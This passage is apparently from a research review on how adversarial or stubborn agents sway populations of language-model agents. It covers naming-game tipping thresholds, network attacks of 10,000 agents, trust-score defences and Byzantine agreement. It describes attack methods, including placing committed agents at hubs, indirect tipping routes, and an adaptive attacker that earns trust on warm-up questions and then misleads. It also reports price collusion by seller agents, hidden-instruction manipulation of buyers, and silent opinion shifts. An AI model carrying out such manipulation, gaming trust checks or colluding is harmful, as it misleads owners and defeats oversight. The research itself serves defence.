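With one persuader, neither kind of message had a consistent effect. No estimate exceeded 0.9 thousandths, and the signs changed between models and controls. The persuader may still have had influence, but this would be hard to detect if most agents saw its posts in every round, because there would be few agents with low exposure to compare them with. Agents' own actions also affect what they see later, so all of these figures are associations and may not be causal.

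The study found that agents who amplified a persuader's position had usually moved towards it beforehand. This supports the first half of a cascade, in which converts pass on the persuader's messages, but not the second half, in which those messages convert others. The evidence suggests that two persuaders influenced agents mainly through direct exposure, contrary to the paper's title, but it doesn't show how a single persuader influenced them.

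### Shifts that agents do not mention

Agents rarely announced the changes that the probes detected. They stated a reversal of opinion in only 0.18% of their messages, a firmer view in 0.11% and a softer one in 12.4%. But they did pick up the persuaders' style, and by the second and third rounds, 94% of their messages used a type of appeal that a persuader had already used.

One reason may be that the prompts tell an agent its current stance but not its previous one. An agent that reads "you somewhat agree" has little reason to say it has changed its mind. Agents with continuous memory might mention such changes more often. Even so, an owner who reads only an assistant's messages could easily miss that the assistant now favours a different outcome.

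### Stubbornness as a choice

The researchers made the persuaders in these experiments stubborn, but in an open population each owner can choose how stubborn to make an agent. *Social Power Games for Parallel Friedkin–Johnsen Models* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice in the anchored model. Each agent picks its own anchoring, up to some limit, to try to maximise its social power, which is the attacker's share calculated for any agent.

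They prove that in a single discussion each agent should choose the maximum, whatever the others do, provided at least one other agent is anchored. This holds in any network where influence can travel from every agent to every other and each agent gives some weight to its own current belief.

The random walk from the anchored model explains why. An agent's social power is the chance that a walk from a randomly chosen agent stops at it. If the agent becomes more anchored, a walk that reaches it is more likely to stop there. If no other agent is anchored, every walk already stops at this one, so further anchoring doesn't increase its power.

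Social power always adds up to 1 across the group, so agents can gain it only at one another's expense. Hardening becomes harmful to the group as a whole when disagreement has a cost, as a game with two assistants shows. One starts at 1, for the hotel, and the other at 0, for the valley. Each owner makes its assistant either flexible, with a susceptibility of ψ = 0.8, or firm, with ψ = 0.2. From the settled equation, the first assistant's influence and the gap that remains between their beliefs are

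influence = (1 − ψ₁)(1 + ψ₂) / [2(1 − ψ₁ψ₂)]

gap = (1 − ψ₁)(1 − ψ₂) / (1 − ψ₁ψ₂)

Let the owner's payoff be the assistant's influence minus c times the gap, where c measures how much the owner loses from disagreement.

| First assistant | Second assistant | First's influence | Gap | First's payoff, c = 0.5 | First's payoff, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
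| Firm | Flexible | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Flexible | Firm | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Firm | Firm | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

At c = 0.5, a firm assistant does better than a flexible one against either kind of opponent. The owners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where both choose firmness and get 0.17 each, although they would get 0.44 each if both stayed flexible.

At c = 1, the best choice depends on the opponent. Holding firm is still better against a flexible assistant, but against a firm one, giving way loses only 0.05 while holding out loses 0.17. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The game changes to chicken at c = 0.75.

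In a game of chicken, an owner gains by fixing an assistant's position in advance and making sure the other side knows it. If both owners do this, each unaware of the other's commitment, neither assistant can yield. The scheduling negotiations by Smith and colleagues are probably games of chicken, since holding out often left both users without a meeting.

The proof assumes that attention weights stay fixed. Agents that learned to ignore a peer who never moves would reduce the reward for stubbornness.

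### When to be stubborn

Two firm assistants never fully close the gap between their beliefs in a single discussion. They can still come to agree over a series of meetings if each meeting starts from the beliefs they held at the end of the last one. Each meeting leaves two thirds of the gap, so they need six meetings to get closer together than two flexible assistants get in one.

Bernardo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying leadership in climate negotiations*, treat such a series of meetings as a game in which each party's move is to defend its opinion stubbornly. In Wang's (2023) *A social power game for the concatenated opinion dynamics with stubborn agents*, each party has a limited number of occasions to speak, which it divides among the meetings. The more often it speaks in a meeting, the more firmly it holds its opinion there. If all parties hear each other equally and speaking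 adds only a little stubbornness, each party's best plan is to use all its occasions as early as possible, whatever the others do.

Suppose one of the two assistants is firm in the first meeting and flexible in the second, while the other does the opposite. Although each is firm once, the one that is firm first ends up with an influence of 0.79 and the other with 0.21. The first meeting brings their beliefs close together, so the assistant that is firm in the second is defending a position already near its opponent's.

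Wang also gives a limit on how much social power a party can gain in later meetings. With n parties, the most a party can gain at meeting s + 1 is (1 − 1/n) multiplied by the highest stubbornness at each of the first s meetings. With four parties and a highest stubbornness of 0.6 at every meeting, the limit is 0.45 at the second meeting and about 0.06 at the sixth.

Speaking early is not always best when stubbornness is this strong. In Wang's counterexample, four parties can each speak in six of ten meetings. One party does better by speaking in the first five and the seventh than by speaking in the first six. Its last turn has more influence in the seventh meeting, where only one rival speaks, than in the sixth, where all three do.

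The evidence from real negotiations is limited. *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations* applies the model to the talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement and gives the European Union the highest social power up to 2006. The EU attended only a few meetings in that period but scored highest on stubbornness. However, the stubbornness score is based on how often a party spoke. A party that speaks often may be drafting a compromise, and attendance and speech counts don't measure whether its position changed.

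Votes can make a minority more stubborn and so more influential. In *Intransigence or compromise*, Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026) model a series of meetings that each end with a vote, whose result is the median opinion. Agents whose opinions are further from this result than a set tolerance refuse to move in the next meeting, while the others compromise. In one example, four of five agents start at 0 and one at 1. Without votes, they eventually agree on the average, 0.2. With votes, the dissenter refuses to move in the first meeting and pulls the others to 0.64. That is close enough for the dissenter to start compromising, and the group settles at 0.71. With a somewhat narrower tolerance, the dissenter would hold out for one more meeting and the group would settle at 0.90.

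Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues prove that the agents reach a consensus if the tolerance is at least half the distance between the two most extreme starting opinions. Below that, they may never agree. For example, three agents at 0, 0.5 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.3 never move, because the median is always 0.5 and both outer agents reject it. The rule that losers harden is an assumption worth testing on language-model agents, whose owners could easily write it into a prompt.

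### Speaking first or last

Results from experiments with language models conflict on whether speaking early makes an agent more persuasive. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a leader agent heard from one supportive and one misleading agent. The leader was misled in 30% of cases when the misleading agent spoke first, and never when the supportive agent did. In a second comparison, the rate when the misleading agent went first was 46.7%, so results vary a good deal between runs. The study concludes that the first contribution anchors the leader's reasoning.

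Adding a second misleading agent complicates this explanation. When both misleading agents spoke before the supportive one, the leader was misled in only 10% of cases, less often than when a single misleading agent spoke first. In the debates by Becker, Wahle and colleagues, misinformed agents won over far more peers when they spoke last. An early message can frame the problem, but a late one is more recent and goes unanswered, so the better position may depend on whether others can still reply.

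A persuader with limited resources faces a similar trade-off. *Speaking of Opinions* describes a game in which two opposed persuaders each choose when to start campaigning before a vote. Starting early gives a persuader more time to influence people, but starting late lets it use the same resources at a higher rate just before the vote.

### Markets and bargaining

Buyers and sellers influence each other through prices and offers as well as arguments. Huang and colleagues' study of emergent risks tested agents that pursue their own payoffs. Seller agents gradually began keeping prices high, without being told to collude and without a separate channel for arranging it. Warnings in the prompt often failed to stop such behaviour when it remained profitable and nothing in the environment enforced them.

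A stubborn seller can encourage this kind of collusion without changing any beliefs. If it never lowers its price, its competitors can raise theirs with less fear of losing customers. Belief probes would detect nothing unusual, because each seller may understand the market correctly and prefer the higher profit.

In another test, agents competed for a small amount of cheap computing time and could pay a fee for priority. Two agents could move each other forward in the queue while the rest waited. Such an alliance gives its members influence over the outcome that neither has alone.

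Knowing a counterpart's private information can make stubbornness safer in bargaining. Huang and colleagues describe agents that use their knowledge of a counterpart's constraints to set opening offers that extract as much as possible. In the game of chicken, holding out is risky because the other side may hold out too. But a seller that knows the buyer can pay up to 100 euros can insist on 99 with little risk of losing the sale. An assistant that reveals its owner's limit therefore gives up much of its bargaining power, even if nobody persuades it of anything.

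Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a larger market, in which assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents sold for businesses. Some sellers tried to manipulate the buyers with methods ranging from false credentials to hidden instructions, and the buyers' resistance varied greatly between models. Buyers also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones without their having to be stubborn.

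The first tests of this kind used simpler games. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues had several parties negotiate over a shared project, gave each party secret scores for the possible deals, and in some games made one party greedy or hostile. The models they tested are long out of date, but the negotiation resembles an open population more closely than a quiz does, because the parties want different things and may fail to reach a deal.

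Adding a neutral agent doesn't necessarily prevent such failures. Huang and colleagues found that when parties had conflicting constraints, an agent that only summarised the discussion could not break the deadlock. A summary shows the parties where they disagree but doesn't change their payoffs, so a party that gained by holding out still does.

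## How many committed agents overturn a convention

Many of the things agents must agree on are arbitrary, unlike the best place to watch a meteor shower, which depends on facts. For example, two assistants arranging a booking can both read 3/4 as the third of April or both read it as the fourth of March, but the booking fails if they read it differently. A convention is a shared choice that each agent follows because the others do. An agent that insists on the rival reading will misunderstand nearly everyone it deals with, so it usually takes several such agents to change a convention. Committed agents are stubborn agents that always use the rival convention, and the critical mass is the smallest fraction of all agents that must be committed to overturn the established one.

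### A game with two words

The naming game is a standard model of how conventions form. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a version in which each agent remembers word A, word B or both. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker says one of its words to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already remembers that word, both agents keep only that word. If not, the listener adds it to its memory.

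When an agent that knows both words next matches with another agent on one of them, it keeps only that word. The more common word is more likely to produce a match, so a small chance lead tends to grow until the other word disappears. Even when the agents start evenly split, the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

An averaging agent moves a little towards a stubborn agent at every contact. In the naming game, the majority can completely undo a committed agent's influence. A listener that learns word A from a committed agent forgets it if its next match is on the majority's word, B, and converts only if its next match is on A.

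### Why the threshold is near 10%

Suppose everyone uses B except for a fraction p of agents committed to A. Let x be the share of ordinary agents that know only A, y the share that know only B, and m = 1 − p − x − y the share that know both. If each agent speaks once per unit of time on average, the shares change in a large population as follows:

dx/dt = −xy + m² + mx + (3/2)pm

dy/dt = −xy + m² + my − py

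Each term corresponds to one kind of meeting. When an agent that knows only A meets one that knows only B, the listener learns the second word, so both groups shrink at the rate xy. Two agents that know both words always match, half the time on A and half on B, which adds m² to each group. The last term of the second equation covers agents that learn A from a committed speaker. The last term of the first equation covers agents that know both words and match on A with a committed agent, either as listeners (pm) or as speakers (half as often, because they might say B instead).

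The mix stops changing when both rates are zero. Setting the second rate to zero gives (m + y)² = y. If z is the square root of y, then m = z − z² and x = 1 − p − z. Putting these into the first equation leaves two possibilities. Either z = 0, which means everyone has adopted A, or

p = 2(1 − z)(z² + z − 1) / (1 + z)

For z between 0 and 1, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.0979. If more than 9.79% of agents are committed, no mix of the two words can last, and the population keeps changing until everyone uses A. If fewer are committed, the population can balance at two mixes. It settles at the stable one. The other is a tipping point, and B collapses if the number of agents that know only B falls much below it.

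| Committed agents | Share knowing only B once settled | Share knowing only B at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9% | 74% | 57% |
| 9.79% | 65% | 65% |

As the number of committed agents grows, the two mixes move closer together until they meet at the threshold. At that point, 65% of the population still knows only B, so a convention can seem widely held just before the group abandons it.

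Like Mobilia's zealot on a finite grid, the committed agents always win eventually in a finite population, but below the threshold they must wait for a long run of luck. With 5% committed, the share of agents that know only B must fall by chance from 89% to about 45%. That is a drop of about 44 agents in a population of 100, but about 440 in a population of 1,000, and each additional agent makes the drop less likely by a similar factor. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues find that the average wait grows as e^(αN), where N is the number of agents. If a population of 100 took 1,000 rounds, one of 200 would take roughly a million. By their fit, α is about 20 times as large with 5% committed as with 9%. Above the threshold, the wait grows only as the logarithm of N.

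When agents in a complete network average their opinions, the time a single stubborn agent needs to sway the others grows only in proportion to the number of agents. In the naming game, a single committed agent would take so long to overturn a large population's convention that it would have no practical effect.

The 10% figure depends on the rules. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) finds a threshold of about 7% if only the listener updates its memory after a match. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), thresholds range from 10% to 40% if individuals differ in how committed they are. In one simulation in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), a single committed person overturned the convention of 327 people who talked in groups. This happened when people often failed to settle on a word after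 their group had agreed on it, but not when they always settled.

Committed agents may also do better if they keep changing contacts. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed agents that move around a network by swapping places with ordinary neighbours. The ordinary agents follow the majority of what they have recently seen around them. In many of the simulations, the committed agents were practically certain to win given enough time, and moving more often did the most to speed up their win.

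### About a quarter of a group of people

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested critical mass with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

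Each of five trials compared two groups of the same size. Confederates made up less than 25% of one group and 25–31% of the other. In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name by the last round. In the groups with more, the new name reached between 72% and 100% of the group. In one trial, the group that adopted the new name had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

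Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a model in which people remember their recent partners and choose the name most likely to pay off. Someone who remembers twelve partners switches when at least seven of them used the new name. If nobody else has switched, this happens about 1.4% of the time when a quarter of all partners are confederates, and about 0.005% of the time when a tenth are. Someone who remembers five partners would switch 0.9% of the time when a tenth are confederates. Longer memories therefore raise the critical mass. The model correctly predicted 80% of the participants' choices when it assumed a memory of 9 to 13 partners.

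This may explain much of the gap between 25% and the theoretical 10%, since agents in the naming game forget a word after a single match. But ten short experiments can't establish an exact figure, and the researchers don't expect 25% to hold everywhere.

### From 2% to 67% in language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a similar game. Each player sees its recent rounds in the prompt, then chooses the letter Q or M. It gains 100 points for matching its partner and loses 50 for a mismatch. Players aren't told that their partners are drawn from a larger group.

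The models' first reactions resemble the rules of the naming game. After one match, Llama 3.1 70B repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after one mismatch it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. By the third interaction, it had begun to favour M. An agent that had played M and then Q, mismatching both times, chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time, when it would have done so 85% of the time if the model treated the letters alike.

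Such differences add up. With an empty memory, the model had chosen the two letters about equally often, but M became the convention in all 40 of its test populations. Flint Ashery and colleagues use "strong convention" for the letter that usually wins and "weak convention" for the other. They then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other.

| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn the strong convention | Needed to overturn the weak convention |
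|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The often-quoted range of 2% to 67% comes from the extremes of this table, excluding the case that needed no committed agents. At 2%, a single agent overturned the convention in a group of 48. But that result rests on only three runs, and those agents remembered three interactions instead of five, which probably made them easier to tip. The 67% is a majority. Thresholds in groups this small also depend on how long the experiment lasts, because a lucky streak can tip 24 agents fairly soon. For every model except Llama 3, the experiment counted only takeovers within 30 rounds.

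Critics objected that it is trivial for a model to repeat a word that has just worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the collective bias, which appears even when individual agents start out unbiased. The models' training data may well have included descriptions of such games, but this hardly matters to an attacker, because agents in use have had the same training.

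### Larger groups follow the model's bias

Running a language model for every move is too expensive for large populations. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded how likely a model is to choose each word given every possible memory. With two words and a memory of up to five interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. A simulated agent looks up its current memory and picks a word with the recorded probabilities. The researchers found that the results closely matched those of real model runs.

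Flint and colleagues tested four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) on eleven pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall", from a benchmark for stereotypes. Talking to one another could strengthen or reverse the agents' individual preferences, or create a preference where they had none. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". They call this mismatch between a group and its members "collective misalignment", which here does not mean a conflict with human values.

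In a small group, whichever word gets an early lead may win. Chance matters less as the group grows, and above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the strong word. In a 2025 preprint by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, the share of GPT-4o populations that chose the strong word in one pair rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% across four increasing population sizes. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

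An attacker who wants a large new population to adopt the strong word therefore doesn't need to intervene, but one who wants the weak word has to work against a bias that is hard to detect by testing agents one at a time.

### Attacks on networks of 10,000 agents

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put the same simulated agents on networks where each has a fixed set of contacts. They studied how conventions form among 1,000 to 100,000 agents and tested attacks on populations of 10,000. The four networks were a complete network, one with a few large hubs, a similar one with links spread much more evenly, and a random network where every agent has exactly four links.

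Topology mostly affected how fast agents agreed. With QwQ-32B, agreement took up to 12 times as long when agents had four links each as in a complete network. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every topology. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "short" and "tall". In complete networks, "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs, but with four links per agent, "short" won at least 94.5%.

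Sparse networks sometimes made agreement possible. Large Llama populations never settled on "young" or "old" in a complete network but always did in the two most even sparse networks. When the researchers reshuffled all the links before every interaction, these populations no longer reached agreement. Interacting repeatedly with the same few neighbours apparently lets agents build small areas of agreement that can spread.

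Every ordinary agent began each attack with a memory full of the established word. Passaro and colleagues looked for the critical mass, the smallest fraction of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. They placed the committed agents in the best-connected, random or least-connected positions. The table shows median critical masses over all models, word pairs and directions of attack.

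| Position of committed agents | Network with large hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The large gaps between positions nearly disappear if one counts conversations instead of agents. In the network with large hubs, the average agent has 8.6 links. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each and the least-connected 35% have about four, but each group makes up about 16% of everybody's contacts, as does a random 16% of agents. In the more even network, all three critical masses make up about 13% of contacts. So a typical attacker on these networks needs to supply about an eighth to a sixth of what agents hear, and can do it with fewer agents by using hubs.

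The critical mass varied widely around these medians. In the network with large hubs, the mean critical mass for committed agents at the hubs was 9.0%, more than three times the median, because some conventions took far more committed agents to overturn. In 27 of the tests, at least 95% of the population had to be committed for the attack to succeed. In seven of these, all with committed agents at the least-connected positions, the new convention replaced the old one only if every agent was already committed to it.

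A median of 2.6% is still 260 agents in a network of 10,000. In the averaging model, the hub attacker could dominate a star of any size alone. A hub has much less power in the naming game, because most of its contacts have other neighbours who still use the old word and keep reinforcing it.

### When one agent is enough

The cases closest to takeover by one agent all involve Llama 3.1 70B and a convention it is biased against. In six of the nine word pairs that Passaro and colleagues could test this way, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned this weak convention. The search for the threshold was accurate only to about 100 agents, so the exact counts are less certain than the conclusion that less than 1% of agents was enough.

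The 2025 preprint helps explain this. In it, Flint and colleagues calculated whether a small deviation from unanimous use of a word dies out or grows. For Llama, deviations from one of the two words, the weak one, grow in seven of the nine word pairs on which large populations can agree. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, deviations die out in every case. A Llama population can keep using its weak word while no agent deviates, but a single committed agent may be enough to start a switch to the other word, which the model's own bias then completes.

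In such a case, the attacker decides whether and when the convention falls but cannot choose the direction. Agents committed to Llama's strong word could overturn the convention with a median of 0.2% of a complete network, while agents committed to its weak word needed 23.7%. Both groups followed the same strategy, so the hundredfold difference comes from how the model responds to the two words.

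Some conventions broke down without any committed agents. Llama populations that started in full agreement on "short" abandoned it in every topology, and those that agreed on "her" did so in every topology except the complete network. The stability calculation doesn't predict this, since small deviations from either word die out in it. Perhaps the agents deviate too often on their own. In the tests by Flint Ashery and colleagues, Llama 3.1 chose the other letter 1.1% of the time after two matches on the weak letter, and 0.1% of the time after two matches on the strong one. In a population of 10,000, a steady rate of 1.1% would produce the rival word about as often as 110 committed agents would. The rate may be lower when an agent remembers five matches.

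### The model that reverses the usual order

In most populations, it took fewer randomly placed committed agents to overturn a convention on sparse networks than on complete ones. The table shows the median critical mass for each model.

| Model | Established convention | Four links each | More even network | Large hubs | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
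| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Chance differences in how many committed contacts each agent has probably explain the usual order. If 10% of agents are committed and everyone has four contacts, about 5% of agents have at least two committed contacts. These agents hear the new word in at least half of their conversations, and once they switch, they can help convert their neighbours. In a complete network, every agent hears the new word in only about 10% of its conversations, so there is no heavily exposed group where the change can begin.

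When committed agents tried to overturn Llama's strong convention, the order reversed, and the complete network was the easiest to tip. One possible reason is that Llama's agents return to their strong word after very little encouragement. In a network with fixed neighbourhoods, a small group of converts would then soon change back, as the neighbours around them kept confirming the strong word. Passaro and colleagues haven't tested this explanation.

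Topology had no clear effect on attacks against Llama's weak convention and no consistent effect on attacks against QwQ's strong convention. The usual order therefore holds in five of the eight rows. Passaro and colleagues warn that tests in which any two agents can meet may overstate how robust a population is, but for Llama's strong conventions, such tests would understate it.

### What two words leave out

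Agents in the naming game have no reason to prefer one word and no way to argue for one. In an open environment, an agent's owner may gain from a particular standard, and the agent can argue for it. Flint and colleagues tested one variant in which agents also gave short justifications for their choices. Larger groups still became more predictable, but the researchers didn't study attacks in this variant.

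The agents also can't recognise a partner who never changes its word, so they can't learn to avoid or ignore it. The game doesn't account for the attacker's losses either. With the payoffs in these experiments, a committed agent loses 50 points in every conversation until its partners begin to switch. Its owner would need enough money or patience to bear those losses, though the attack can end once the new convention is stable. All the agents in each population come from a single model, and their memory is always short. A mixture of models with different biases might have fewer conventions that one agent can overturn.

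With only two words, an attacker also has to move the group directly from one convention to the other. Flint, Aiello and colleagues describe an alternative, indirect tipping, in a 2026 paper of that name. According to Passaro and colleagues' summary, having more possible conventions creates indirect routes between stable states, which changes the resources an attack requires.

An intermediate convention could reduce the number of agents an attacker needs. Suppose a population uses convention A, which its model strongly prefers to C, and B lies in between. Replacing A with C directly requires committing 30% of the population, but replacing A with B requires only 20%, and so does replacing B with C. An attacker who controls 20% of the agents can't replace A with C directly, but it can commit all of them to B until B is established, and then commit them all to C. The critical mass for a route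 is that of its hardest step, because the attacker can use the same agents at every step. A test that compared only A and C would put the critical mass at 30%, although this attacker needs only 20%.

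## Ways to limit one agent's influence

In an anchored group, the attacker's share depends on its position, the number of honest agents, how susceptible they are and how much attention they give the attacker. Abedini and colleagues therefore tested three defences: adding honest agents, making them less susceptible, and reducing the attention they give the attacker. All three usually made attacks less successful. But adding agents helps little where one owner can register fifty of them, less susceptible agents find it harder to agree with one another, and somebody has to decide which agents deserve less attention.

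### More agents and firmer agents

Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally lowered the attack success rate, especially where the attacker already had a weak position. The formulas predict the same pattern. With ψ = 0.6 and equal attention, the attacker's weight in an honest agent's final belief falls from 0.33 to 0.18 in a complete network, but stays at 0.60 when the attacker is at the hub of a star. Larger groups also take more computation to run, because agents exchange more messages. In a complete network, four agents send 12 messages per round and eight send 56.

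Abedini and colleagues suggest making an agent firmer through strict system prompts, access to a verified database, and instructions to examine peers' claims critically. The first two should raise anchoring, and the third should raise peer resistance. In their experiments, they varied the prompts that set the honest agents' agreeableness and persuasiveness. The table shows the attack success rate in groups of six agents, averaged over their six models and both sets of questions.

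| Honest agents | Hub | Complete | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly agreeable, low persuasion | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Highly agreeable, medium persuasion | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Moderately agreeable, low persuasion | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Moderately agreeable, medium persuasion | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Together, the two changes cut the attacker's success roughly in half in every position. In the formulas, persuasive honest agents protect one another by drawing attention away from the attacker. That can't help the leaves around an attacking hub, because they don't communicate with one another. Yet among moderately agreeable agents, the higher persuasion setting lowered the hub attacker's success from 0.58 to 0.43. An agent told to argue for its answer probably also holds it more firmly, so the two prompts don't cleanly separate the traits.

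The averages combine very different results from different models. Ministral-3-14B improved only from 0.71 to 0.66 in the complete network, perhaps because such a small model struggles to maintain an assigned trait. Firmer prompts made GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini, which probably follow the majority, harder to sway from the hub but easier to sway in a complete network. An owner who doesn't know the network's topology can't predict which effect a firmer prompt will have.

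Even where firmness limits an attacker's influence, it makes it harder for honest agents to agree and to correct mistakes. In a complete network of six agents, lowering ψ from 0.6 to 0.2 cuts the attacker's weight in an honest agent's belief from 0.23 to 0.05, but any two honest agents then keep 77% of their initial disagreement, up from 36%. Six assistants that have to book one place may therefore fail to book any. An honest agent that starts out wrong also keeps its mistake and, because firmness adds influence, pulls the others towards it.

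Giving the attacker less attention avoids this drawback. If the honest agents keep ψ at 0.6 but give the attacker half as much attention, the attacker's weight drops from 0.23 to 0.13, and the disagreement among the honest agents shrinks as much as before. However, it is difficult to find out which agent is the attacker.

### Trust scores

Abedini and colleagues give this task to a central owner, who scores the agents on questions with known answers. The full version of the scheme works as follows:

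1. **Warm-up.** The agents answer ten questions. The owner counts only the answer each agent gives before it hears from its peers.
2. **Scoring.** An agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy, which widens the gap between good and bad agents. An accuracy of 80% gives a score of 0.64, and 50% gives 0.25.
3. **Weighting.** The owner attaches the sender's score to every message. A prompt tells listeners to rank their peers by score, add up the scores behind each option, and follow the most trusted peers even against a majority.
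4. **Updating.** On a random fifth of later questions, the owner checks the agents' first answers again and adjusts their scores.

The score changes gradually so that one unlucky answer does little damage. At each check, the owner subtracts the current score from the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) to get an error. The running error becomes 80% of its previous value plus 20% of the new error, and the score moves by 0.4 times this running error, within the limits of 0 and 1. If the running error starts at zero and an attacker with a perfect score begins answering every question wrongly, its score falls to 0.42 after four checks and to zero after seven. The owner checks only one question in five, so reaching zero takes about 35 questions.

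The researchers compared the full scheme with two simpler ones. In one, the owner freezes the scores after the warm-up. In the other, there is no warm-up, and every agent starts with a score of 0.5. They also tested an adaptive attacker, which recognises the warm-up questions, answers them correctly and then misleads its peers. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the three attacker positions and both sets of questions.

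| Model | No defence | Fixed attacker, updates only | Fixed attacker, warm-up only | Adaptive attacker, warm-up only | Adaptive attacker, warm-up and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

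With Qwen3-235B, the warm-up cut the fixed attacker's success rate from 0.22 to 0.03. When the attacker earned trust first, its success rate rose to 0.61, nearly three times the rate without any defence. Continued updates reduced it to 0.08.

The adaptive attacker does so well against frozen scores because the trust prompt instructs listeners to follow the most trusted agent. Without a defence, GPT-OSS-120B resisted the attacker in 91% of cases, probably by siding with the majority. The trust prompt instructs it not to side with the majority, and the attacker's success rose to 0.95.

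Only Ministral and Qwen ended up safer with the full scheme than with no defence. GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax recovered partly, but an adaptive attacker still misled them more often than an attacker did when nobody kept scores. In Abedini and colleagues' table, updates without a warm-up raised the fixed attacker's success with MiniMax from 0.10 to 0.16, although they write that trust scores helped every model against that attacker. Perhaps the equal starting scores gave the listeners no guidance while the prompt steered them away from the majority.

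A cleverer attacker could do better against the full scheme. Because the scores depend only on first answers, it could answer every question correctly at first and then pretend to change its mind during the discussion, without losing any trust. It could also behave well on everything except the few decisions its owner cares about. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that stopping an attacker with such a narrow goal might require a more complex defence.

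The scheme also departs from their threat model, as they note, because it needs a central owner who knows some of the true answers. An open environment may have no such owner, and there is no true answer to check when agents are choosing a meeting slot or a price. Accuracy is also a poor guide to motives, since the assistant that earns a commission on the city hotel might get every warm-up question right.

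### Agreement among traitors

Since around 1980, computer scientists have studied how machines can agree when some are faulty and nobody knows which. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army whose generals must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors. Researchers still call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way at all.

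Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. One hears "attack" from the commander, but the other says it heard "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the other is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant must attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant that hears "retreat" must retreat, so a traitorous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat by giving them different orders.

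A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what it heard and acts on the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, it is outnumbered. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

This bound assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that everybody notices when a message is missing. The basic solution also requires every general to be able to write to every other. If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, the bound no longer applies, because a traitor can no longer misquote anyone.

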